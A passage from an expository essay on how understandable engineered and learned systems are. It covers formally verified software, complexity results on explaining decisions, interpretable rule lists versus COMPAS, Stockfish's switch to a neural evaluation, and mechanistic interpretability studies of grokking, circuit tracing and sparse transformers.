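The engineers in all these cases at least knew what each part was supposed to be. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording set that knowledge aside in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), where they applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers had designed the chip with only about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts had already reconstructed its wiring from photographs. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the whole chip and record every transistor at every moment, which is far more than anybody can do with a brain.

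The researchers ran three games on the 6502 chip, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. In one test, modeled on studies of brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game, although no transistor in a 6502 is specific to a particular game. Each does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and a fault can affect one game and spare another because the games use the operation differently. A careless researcher might have wrongly concluded from the test that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

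With another method, Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen. They found some, but those transistors don't represent brightness in any useful sense. With a third method, they searched for patterns across many transistors and picked up real features of the chip, including its clock signal. They could recognize these features because they already knew how processors work. They concluded that the methods had revealed interesting structure but hadn't produced a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

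A student with the manual can learn the 6502 microprocessor's registers, instructions and arithmetic unit in a few weeks. The chip is the same with or without the manual, so human design alone doesn't make it comprehensible. Someone trying to understand it also needs a usable description of the design, or a good way to recover it.

Jonas and Kording mostly limited themselves to watching and damaging a chip while it ran other people's games, so their experiment doesn't show that nobody could recover its design. An engineer could write short programs and see what each instruction did. She could also trace the wiring and look for familiar circuits, since people tend to build adders in a small number of ways. Chip companies often succeed in reverse-engineering their competitors' products, and they rely on knowing the habits of other engineers. That knowledge would help much less with a circuit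 produced by a search process.

### Two programs with proofs

Some hand-built programs are in much better condition. The best known is seL4, a *kernel*, which is the central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a mathematical proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, and took about two person-years to write. The proof has about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into seL4 itself, and the rest went into methods and tools that other projects could reuse.

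The proof was worth having. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found 144 more.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes a proof that the translated program will behave as the original should. The compiler and its proof together came to about 42,000 lines and took three person-years. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found by testing several compilers with millions of random programs. The researchers found a few bugs in the parts of CompCert that had no proof, but after about six years of processor time, they had found none of the kind of optimization error they found in every other compiler they tested.

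The two teams made it possible to prove their programs correct by limiting what they built. The seL4 developers left device drivers and file systems out of the kernel. They also avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, and allowed interruptions only at a few chosen points, so they rarely had to consider two things happening at once. Leroy divided the translation into 14 steps and precisely defined the languages each step translates from and to. If each step preserves the program's behavior, so does the whole sequence, and an engineer can improve one step without redoing the proofs of the others.

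In CompCert, each step has a stated purpose, affects the others only through its output, and has a proof that fails if somebody breaks the step. XCON lacked these features. Any rule could depend on any fact that another rule had recorded, and nobody had written down exactly what a rule was supposed to achieve. Human authorship made CompCert's features possible but did not guarantee them, since people also wrote XCON and the climate models. RIME's modules were an attempt to add some of the same discipline when several thousand rules already existed.

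Verification takes a lot of work, especially when a change affects many parts of the system. Klein and colleagues describe adding a feature to seL4 that affected less than 5% of the code but took roughly a person-year to re-verify, because so much of the proof relied on what had changed. DEC's maintainers were changing about 12 rules a day and couldn't have worked this way. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and at seL4's total rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying 30 million would take about 69,000 person-years. Better tools should reduce that figure, though larger programs may also have more complicated interactions.

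A proof also isn't the same as understanding. Hardly anyone will read the 200,000 lines of seL4's proof, and they don't need to, because a small, trusted program checks every step. People do have to read the specification, which was almost 5,000 lines long, and trust the proof's assumptions. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the 600 lines of assembly were correct.

More fundamentally, both jobs have an exact definition of success. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code requires. Nobody has a definition like that for common sense, and the goal of predicting the climate doesn't specify which errors matter. To verify Cyc, a team would first have had to specify everything a sensible person would conclude about everyday things.

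### Code that no person wrote

Language models now also write programs, which are neither sets of learned weights nor hand-built in the usual sense. The code looks like a programmer's, with names, comments and separate functions, and engineers can test and trace it with the tools they already use. Someone who prefers readable parts should certainly prefer this code to the network that produced it.

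But the engineer who accepts such code may be in the position of the DEC group that took over XCON, without an original author like McDermott to consult. She can ask the model why it included a particular check. The answer may be correct and useful, or it may be a plausible reason produced after the fact, like the physicians' justifications. Even with a comment for every line, she still has to work out what the code does by reading it if she can't tell which comments are accurate.

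Speed makes this worse. Suppose a model converts a program of 500,000 lines into another language in a week, and a careful reviewer can review 300 lines an hour. She would need almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to review the new version, and keeping up with the model would take more than 40 reviewers. If they read only a sample, most of the program could go unread, even if it were easy to understand.

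A conversion is also one of the easier cases, because the old program can serve as a partial specification. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference, although they learn nothing about inputs they don't try. For a new program, somebody first has to decide what counts as correct.

Formal proof is promising here because it doesn't depend on trusting the author. If a model had written half of CompCert's proof, the checker would have accepted or rejected each step in the same way. Models might also make proofs much less work to write. People would still have to read the specification, at human speed, closely enough to know that it describes what they want.

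## Rules, trees and networks compared at equal size and equal accuracy

XCON, Cyc and seL4 did such different jobs that we can't tell from their histories whether rules in general are easier to understand than networks. To find out, we need to compare models of the same size or the same accuracy. Theorists have mostly matched models by size, while people who fit models to court and credit records have matched them by accuracy.

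### Asking a model for a reason

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure interpretability by how much work a computer, rather than a person, must do to answer a question about one of a model's decisions, and by how fast that work grows with the size of the model. They consider one kind of model more interpretable than another if these questions are easier to answer for it.

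Their models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no verdict. One of their questions is how small a change could flip a decision. A rejected loan applicant might want to know this because it would tell her how close she came.

For a decision tree, the computer finds the fewest changes that would alter the verdict by working up from the bottom. Suppose a tree first checks whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. If it is, patients over 75 are high-risk; if it isn't, smokers are. Everybody else is low-risk. At the smoking question, a 60-year-old non-smoker with normal blood pressure is one change away from a high-risk verdict. At the age question she is also one change away, but reaching that question requires changing her blood pressure too, so that route takes two. The minimum is therefore one. The computer visits each question once, so a tree with a million endpoints needs only about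 a million short steps.

A linear model is just as easy. The computer ranks the inputs by how far changing each one would move the score towards the other verdict, then changes them in that order until the verdict flips.

Networks with hidden layers can be much harder, as a museum example shows. The museum's corridors meet at junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. The network has one input per junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there and 0 if not. For each corridor between junctions u and v, one unit computes max(1 − u − v, 0), which is 1 if nobody is watching the corridor and 0 otherwise. The network accepts an arrangement of guards if these units add up to 0. It rejects a museum with no guards, and the smallest number of inputs that must change for it to accept is the smallest number of guards that can watch every corridor.

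Computer scientists call this the vertex cover problem, and Barceló and colleagues use it in their proof. It is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly on every map, and most experts believe none exists. With 100 junctions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of guards. Good methods avoid trying them all, but they still take impractically long on the hardest large maps.

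Barceló and colleagues analyzed two other questions in the same way. The first is what smallest set of input values settles a decision, whatever the other values are. In their example, a journal rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. The second is how many ways of filling in the remaining inputs would produce a yes when some inputs are fixed.

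| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | NP-complete | Quick | Harder than NP-complete |
| Number of ways to get a yes | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. *#P-complete* problems are the counting counterparts of NP-complete ones. Experts believe they are harder than NP-complete problems, but no one has proved it.

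Finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is surprisingly hard for trees: the problem is NP-complete. The path a case takes through a tree always supplies a set that settles the decision, but some of those facts may have made no difference. Counting is hard for linear models, although a computer can quickly get a good estimate for them, which it can't do for networks in general. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, but networks are never easier than either, and they are harder on most of the questions.

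For a restricted class of networks, and under a further unproven assumption, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6. But the main results for networks don't depend on depth, since the problems are already hard with only a few layers.

These results measure how hard a model is for a computer to analyze, which is a poor guide to how well a person can understand it. Anyone can understand the museum network, because each hidden unit means "nobody is watching this corridor", but it is a hard case for the computer. The hospital's 10,000-input linear model is an easy case, even though it has too many weights for anyone to take in. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability, and they point out that their questions concern single decisions, not the general relationships a model has learned. Given the usual assumptions, their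 results rule out a method that is quick on every network, but the networks that training produces might be easier than the worst case.

### Finding the part that does the work

More recent results concern *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for some behavior. If 30 units out of a million were enough to produce a particular answer, a researcher could study those 30 and ignore the rest. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard it is to find such circuits in multilayer networks. Most versions of the problem they considered were NP-hard or worse, even in shallow networks, and for many of them even finding an approximate answer was intractable in general.

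Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier goal that might still be useful, which they call a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Suppose a researcher switches off the units of a network one after another. The network gives the answer she wants to explain when every unit is on but not when every unit is off, so at some point switching off one more unit must change that answer. By repeatedly halving the range she searches, she can find such a point among 1,000 units in about ten tests. The units still on just before the change form the quasi-minimal circuit. At least one of them is indispensable, but many others may do nothing.

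Transformers contain multilayer networks of this kind, so there is little reason to expect the general problem to be easier for them. But this still concerns only the worst case, and a researcher can learn something from a small circuit without finding the smallest one.

Other theorists have extended the approach beyond single models and negative results. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers groups of models that decide together, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate contributions from their inputs, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

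A group of models that vote can be hard to analyze even when every member is tiny. Suppose a logic puzzle has 100 conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A tree with three questions can check one condition, so 100 trees can check them all. With 99 more trees that always vote no, the majority votes yes only if all 100 conditions hold. A person could read any of these trees in a few seconds, but finding an input that gets a yes from the group means solving the puzzle, and puzzles of this type are NP-complete.

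### One job in several forms

Another drawback of comparing models at equal size is that they may not be able to do the same job. The museum example shows how much the sizes needed for the same job can differ. Suppose the museum has 10 separate corridors with a junction at each end, making 20 junctions in all.

A network needs 10 hidden units to check whether each of 10 corridors has a guard on at least one end. A rule list needs 10 rules of the form "if neither end of this corridor has a guard, reject", followed by "otherwise accept". A decision tree that checks the corridors in order has 2,047 leaves. A full decision table has 1,048,576 rows, one for each possible arrangement of guards.

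Reordering the questions can't get the tree below 1,024 endpoints. There are 1,024 ways to post exactly one guard in each corridor, all acceptable, and each needs its own endpoint. If two of them shared an endpoint, the guard in at least one corridor would be at opposite ends in the two arrangements, so the path to that endpoint could not include a question about either end. The tree would then wrongly accept an arrangement that left that corridor empty.

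With 20 corridors, the network has 20 hidden units and the list has 20 rules, but the tree has about 2 million endpoints and the table has about a trillion rows. A quick method for analyzing trees doesn't help much if the tree has to be 100,000 times larger than the network or the list. Letting branches rejoin solves the problem in this case, because the resulting diagram needs only 40 questions. The quick methods that Barceló and colleagues describe also work on these diagrams.

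However, rules aren't always the most compact form. A linear model can check whether more than half of 100 switches are on by adding them up. The same check would take about 10²⁹ separate rules if each rule named 51 switches that must all be on. The most readable form therefore depends on the task, so it is risky to rank rules, trees and networks without specifying one.

### Three rules against 130 factors

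Many American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS with a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida court data. The full list predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

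COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives and of true and false negatives.

People designed the opaque model, COMPAS, from surveys and their own expertise, while a learning algorithm produced the transparent one. Rudin adds that, going by its documentation, COMPAS would be readable too if its owner published it. Because COMPAS is opaque as a trade secret, the example doesn't show that a complicated model is unreadable. It does show that most of the 130 factors added little or nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

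The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks enter 1% of the factors wrongly, about 73% of 130-factor forms will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of three-factor forms. Rudin also notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge with the rule list could see at once that it leaves this out too, and allow for it.

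CORELS keeps its rule lists short by penalizing each rule. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, and trying every possible list might take until the end of the universe. But CORELS rules out large groups of lists without trying them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. This is a good reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from worst-case results about networks too.

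Rudin argues more broadly that a model need not be less interpretable to be more accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Her interest in readable models came from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms she tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained far more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. The organizers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead built a readable model, which was just as accurate and won a prize.

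Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer has to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that deployers would then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for these decisions. That seems right, because such a proof is very difficult. Rudin's milder alternative, that companies should have to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task, would be much easier to satisfy.

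### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin attributes these results to the size of the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the data allow many different models to do well, the set is large and probably includes some that simpler models can approximate. Those simpler models may then be accurate enough to belong to the set too.

Limited data is one reason many models score about equally well. If a model is right about 70% of 1,000 test cases, chance alone would typically move that figure by about 1.5 percentage points. A network that scores 71% and a rule list that scores 70% may therefore be equally good. Arrests also depend on many things that court records don't contain, such as whom the defendant meets next month, so a more elaborate model may not predict them any better.

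Rudin says "often" and "probably", and the argument needs those words, because a large set of accurate models can still contain no simple ones. Suppose a museum has 1,000 separate corridors and perfectly recorded data. A model that omits half the corridors will make mistakes on arrangements that leave those corridors empty. There may be many accurate models, but each has to include nearly every corridor.

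Text is more like the museum than the court records, since there is always another fact that would improve some prediction. Knowing that tires are usually black helps with very few sentences, but a model that leaves out every fact of that kind will be noticeably worse. A commenter on Wentworth's post made an exception for data so noisy that a simple model captures everything predictable in it. Recidivism data appears to be like this, and the Rashomon argument explains why such cases might be common in courts, banks and hospitals. The argument gives much less reason to expect a small, readable model of everything people write about.

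Images are somewhere in between. Rudin grants that rules about individual pixels would make no sense, and that deep learning has done much better than other methods here. She proposes changing the network. She and her colleagues added a layer that compares parts of a new picture with *prototypes*, which are parts of pictures from the training data. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in the training pictures, and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the originals.

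A birdwatcher can follow this explanation, and unlike one made up afterwards, it describes a calculation the network carries out. But the design makes only the last step readable. The network also learned how to measure similarity, and the features it compares come from ordinary hidden layers, which still contain most of what it learned. If it matched two throats because both pictures were slightly blurred, the prototypes alone wouldn't reveal that.

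### What people do with a model they can see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people use a readable model better, which complexity theory and accuracy figures cannot establish. They published their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online.

The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a linear model. Some had a model that used the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight features. Within each group, some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and the rest could see only the inputs and the prediction. On ordinary apartments, both models gave the same predictions after rounding, so any difference in what people did must have come from how the researchers presented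 the model.

People who could see the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing what their model would predict, an ability close to what Lipton called simulatability. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. On typical apartments, participants would have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom, regardless of how few people would live there. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, even though the weights might have helped them notice the error. A repeat with 750 new participants, using prices a tenth as high, produced the same result.

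In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. This time, seeing the weights did not affect how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the weights again made participants worse at correcting the mistake, except for those who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices.

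Transparency can still be useful. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the weights and realized that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been much harder to discover with a black box. The display helped the researchers, who were examining the model at leisure for weaknesses, but got in the way of the participants, who had to price one apartment after another.

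*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports an experiment with a different task, in which people used explanations to judge which of two models was more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect on how often they were right. But the simplest explanation method, a kind of linear model, worked best, which agrees with the apartment experiments.

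These results apply most directly to members of the public reading small linear models. The hidden models in the apartment experiments were the same simple formulas with their weights covered up, so we can't infer from them how a tree would compare with a network. A bank's auditor with training and a week for the task might do much better than someone paid $2.50 for a short online task.

### Stockfish before and after its network

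Chess offers an unusually clean comparison because the same program has used both a hand-built and a learned model for the same job. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, looks ahead through possible moves and scores how good each resulting position is. For years, it computed this score with what its developers call the classical evaluation, a formula built from chess concepts that experts had written by hand.

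In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could do this job instead. It takes basic facts about a position as input, and they trained it on evaluations of millions of positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 of 60,000 test games against the classical version, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. In a further 40,000 games with more time per move, the lead was 89 points.

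The gap grew as the networks improved. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, puts it at about 250 points, at which the stronger side should score around 81%. The developers kept the hand-written code for several releases in case it could supply useful inputs to the network, but it never did. In 2023 they deleted it, which removed about a quarter of the program. Their note, in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, describes the code as probably the best of its class, but no longer important to the engine's strength. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it.

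This case is harder for Rudin's view than the court records are. The hand-written evaluation used the sort of meaningful features she recommends, which experts had spent years choosing and testing, but it still lost to the network by a wide margin. This is probably because chess has no noise. Everything that matters is on the board, so a model that captures one more subtle pattern plays slightly better, and there are many patterns to capture. Nobody has hand-written an evaluation that matches the network, so the two can't be compared at equal performance.

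It is harder to measure what chess players lost. With the classical evaluation, a programmer could look up how much of a score came from king safety, for example, and change that part alone. But the evaluation was not completely transparent, because the developers tuned its values by playing huge numbers of test games, and nobody needed to know why a bonus should be 23 points rather than 25.

Users in a 2023 forum discussion, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, disagreed about how much the old formula had explained. One wrote that the engine had never played like a human anyway, and that if the network won by breaking old principles, students could start rewriting the textbooks. To do that, students would have to work out for themselves why the network's moves were good, since it outputs only a number. Another user answered that the terms of the old formula corresponded to the positional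 factors described by Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion. He said grandmasters found it useful to compare the old and new scores, because a disagreement could point them to an interesting pattern.

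## How far large learned models have been understood

Stockfish's network outputs only a score, but anyone can download its weights. With this kind of access, researchers in mechanistic interpretability read a network's weights, record its activity on many inputs, and alter parts of it to see what changes. When they succeed, people can understand a network that was opaque before, although nobody has changed it, so its opacity was partly due to the methods people had used to study it.

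### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

One of the most complete successes involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112, so that 100 plus 50 is 37. The network had 512 hidden units and roughly 227,000 parameters. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorized those pairs and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it answered the rest correctly too.

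Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights that it was using trigonometry:

1. It turns each number into an angle. If one hour is 1/113 of a full turn, 100 becomes 318.6° and 50 becomes 159.3°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It adds the angles, using the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching formula for sines. The total here is 477.9°, which is the same direction as 117.9°, so the clock's wraparound takes care of itself.
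3. It compares the total with the angle of every possible answer, and scores each answer by the cosine of the difference. The angle for 37 is 117.9°, so the difference is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.
4. It repeats all this with other step sizes and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because the scores would otherwise be too close. With steps of 1/113 of a turn, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, 37. The network used five larger steps, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times that size. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 about −2.

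The wave patterns in the weights might have been incidental, so the researchers also tested whether the network relied on them. Its performance became much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, but its error fell by 70% when they removed all the others. A formula with only the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The account of individual units was less complete, with 433 of the 512 closely following a single frequency.

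Knowing the algorithm also helped explain the training. The network seemed to improve suddenly, but the researchers tracked the five waves and found that they had been growing for thousands of passes beforehand. The sudden improvement came when the network shed what it had memorized.

Here people can say what most of the parts do and predict the behavior of the whole, even though a learning algorithm set every weight. But the researchers needed a lot of manual work to explain how the model performs a task with fewer than 13,000 possible inputs, and mathematicians had known the formulas for centuries.

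*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network that had learned to multiply on the same kind of clock was adding exponents. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except 0 is a power of one particular number, so two of these numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. With seven hours, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock.) When researchers first looked for waves in such networks, they found nearly every frequency instead of a handful, which suggested a messier algorithm, but the mess came from the analysis. Once the analysis used the exponents, only a few frequencies stood out.

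Both analyses examined the same weights. A reader who didn't know about exponents in modular arithmetic could have studied those weights for years and concluded that the network had no clear structure.

The task doesn't fully determine what a network learns, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for clock addition. Networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as the clock had hours (56 for a 113-hour clock), while one-layer transformers used far fewer. So even for the same small task, how much there is to understand can depend on the architecture.

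### Splitting a language model into features

A single neuron in a language model may help represent many concepts because of superposition. Researchers therefore try to split the network's activity into *features*, each of which ideally represents one concept.

The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to reproduce the activity of a layer in the model being studied. It has many more units than that layer, but its training penalizes it for using more than a few at a time. Suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 4. If the autoencoder has learned a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can describe both activities with a single number, 5. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

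A list of active features doesn't explain how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a related tool called a *transcoder*, which learns to do the hidden units' calculation instead of copying their activity. They could then replace the hidden units with the transcoder's features and check whether the language model still worked.

They tried this on an 18-layer language model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 10 million features, the altered 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original for half of the test passages. The researchers excluded passages where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text. The features reproduced the hidden units' output with an error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and almost 22% in Haiku, even with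 30 million features for Haiku.

Ameisen and colleagues study a particular answer by drawing an *attribution graph*, which links the features that led to it. In one example, they gave a model the made-up organization name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these activate a feature for writing "DAG".

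The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. The researchers can usually remove nine-tenths of the features and other nodes while losing about a fifth of the behavior explained, but the smaller graph often still has tens of thousands of links. They then group similar features by hand to produce a diagram that a person can follow, which explains only one answer to one prompt.

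The graphs also contain *error nodes*, which represent activity that the features failed to reproduce. The researchers add them so that the altered model exactly matches the original's output on the prompt. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the explanation is right. In one representative graph, the features scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that credits partial explanations and 0.61 on a stricter one.

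To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model and measured the effects. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably good for the next layer but much worse many layers later. The graphs therefore seem to be a good source of hypotheses about a model, but researchers have to test each one.

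### What the graphs miss

Haiku's method for ordinary addition can be compared with the clock network's. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses some features that favor answers in roughly the right range and others that work like entries in an addition table. For example, one feature responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and activates features that favor answers ending in 5. Together, these features favor 95. Haiku appears to use many rules of thumb in parallel, without any single feature holding the full answer until the last few layers.

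This means that a large network may not use a short procedure even when one exists. Primary schools teach an addition algorithm that fits on a postcard, but a reader who knew only that algorithm wouldn't recognize what Haiku was doing. (Other researchers have found signs of a clock-like method in language models' addition, so the graphs may not be the simplest description.)

With addition, the researchers could also check their labels by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based only on passages of text. For instance, they had thought that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 stood for any sum ending in 5. They expected to do worse with subjects such as refusals, which involve many fine distinctions and have no complete list of cases to check.

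In other cases, the graphs leave out the important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, and it picked option B, 1945. The graph traces the "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark correct answers. The missing step depended on attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. In *Circuit Tracing*'s acronym example, the word "National" has little influence in the graph, perhaps for the same reason. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

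Error nodes can also hide nearly all of a model's computation. In one test, the model refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This is a problem for safety researchers, who often want to understand how a model handles unusual requests.

Even features that seem clear can be narrower than their names suggest. Twelve prompts led Haiku to write "during", but no feature was active for all of them. Larger transcoders tended to produce even more specific features. A more complete account of the model therefore has more parts to read, and may leave people further from the general concept they were looking for.

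### Reading words from inside the network

A newer method, the *Jacobian lens*, converts a network's state at a given layer into a ranked list of words, without anyone having to label features by hand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for activity that could lead a model to say a particular word, immediately or later. At each layer, they measured how small changes in the network's state would affect its later outputs, then averaged the results over a thousand passages to get a fixed formula for the conversion.

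In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in some layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" in layers after that. The output contained only the copied sentence.

Such lists could reflect side effects that don't influence the model's answers, so the researchers changed the activity behind them. When they asked Sonnet to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens. They replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and Sonnet answered "rugby". Over many such trials, swapping directions from the lens moved the new word into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

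They also split the activity for each concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

Language models are a partial exception to the premise that learning algorithms don't attach readable names to what they learn. They have to produce words, so training links some of their internal directions to words, and researchers can find these links without inventing labels.

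Most of the network's activity still has no such name. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these word directions were active at a time, and that they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable part to thoughts a person can describe, and the rest to the brain activity that controls breathing and posture.

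However, the share of variation is a poor measure of importance. With the strongest word directions removed, Sonnet could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that required combining two facts fell almost to zero under the heaviest removal. Removing the directions hurt Sonnet's performance on math problems less when it could write out its steps.

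The lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it can miss concepts that have no single-token name (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers warn that a bad habit might become so well practiced that it no longer involves the word directions. They recommend the lens as one tool for checking models and don't claim that it would reveal every sophisticated plan.

### Training networks to be readable

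The transcoders and the lens were both applied to networks that nobody had trained to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to be easier to understand. They used Python code as training data and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

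They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a set standard. They did the same with an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer that was about equally good at predicting code. The circuits left in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller.

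This comparison at equal performance is more direct than one between a rule list and a network. Both models were transformers with about the same overall skill, but restricting one model's connections made it much easier to analyze. So the difficulty can't come only from how much a model has learned. A factor of 16 would make little difference to Byrnes's trillion parameters, but it matters a great deal for a small task, where a circuit with 9 connections fits in a diagram and one with 144 is hard to hold in mind.

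The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues also checked that the model relied on the circuits to do the tasks. The model could still do them when every unit outside the circuits was frozen at its average value, but did much worse when the circuits were removed and the rest was left in place.

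Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05. The researchers correctly predicted from this that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same error on long lists.

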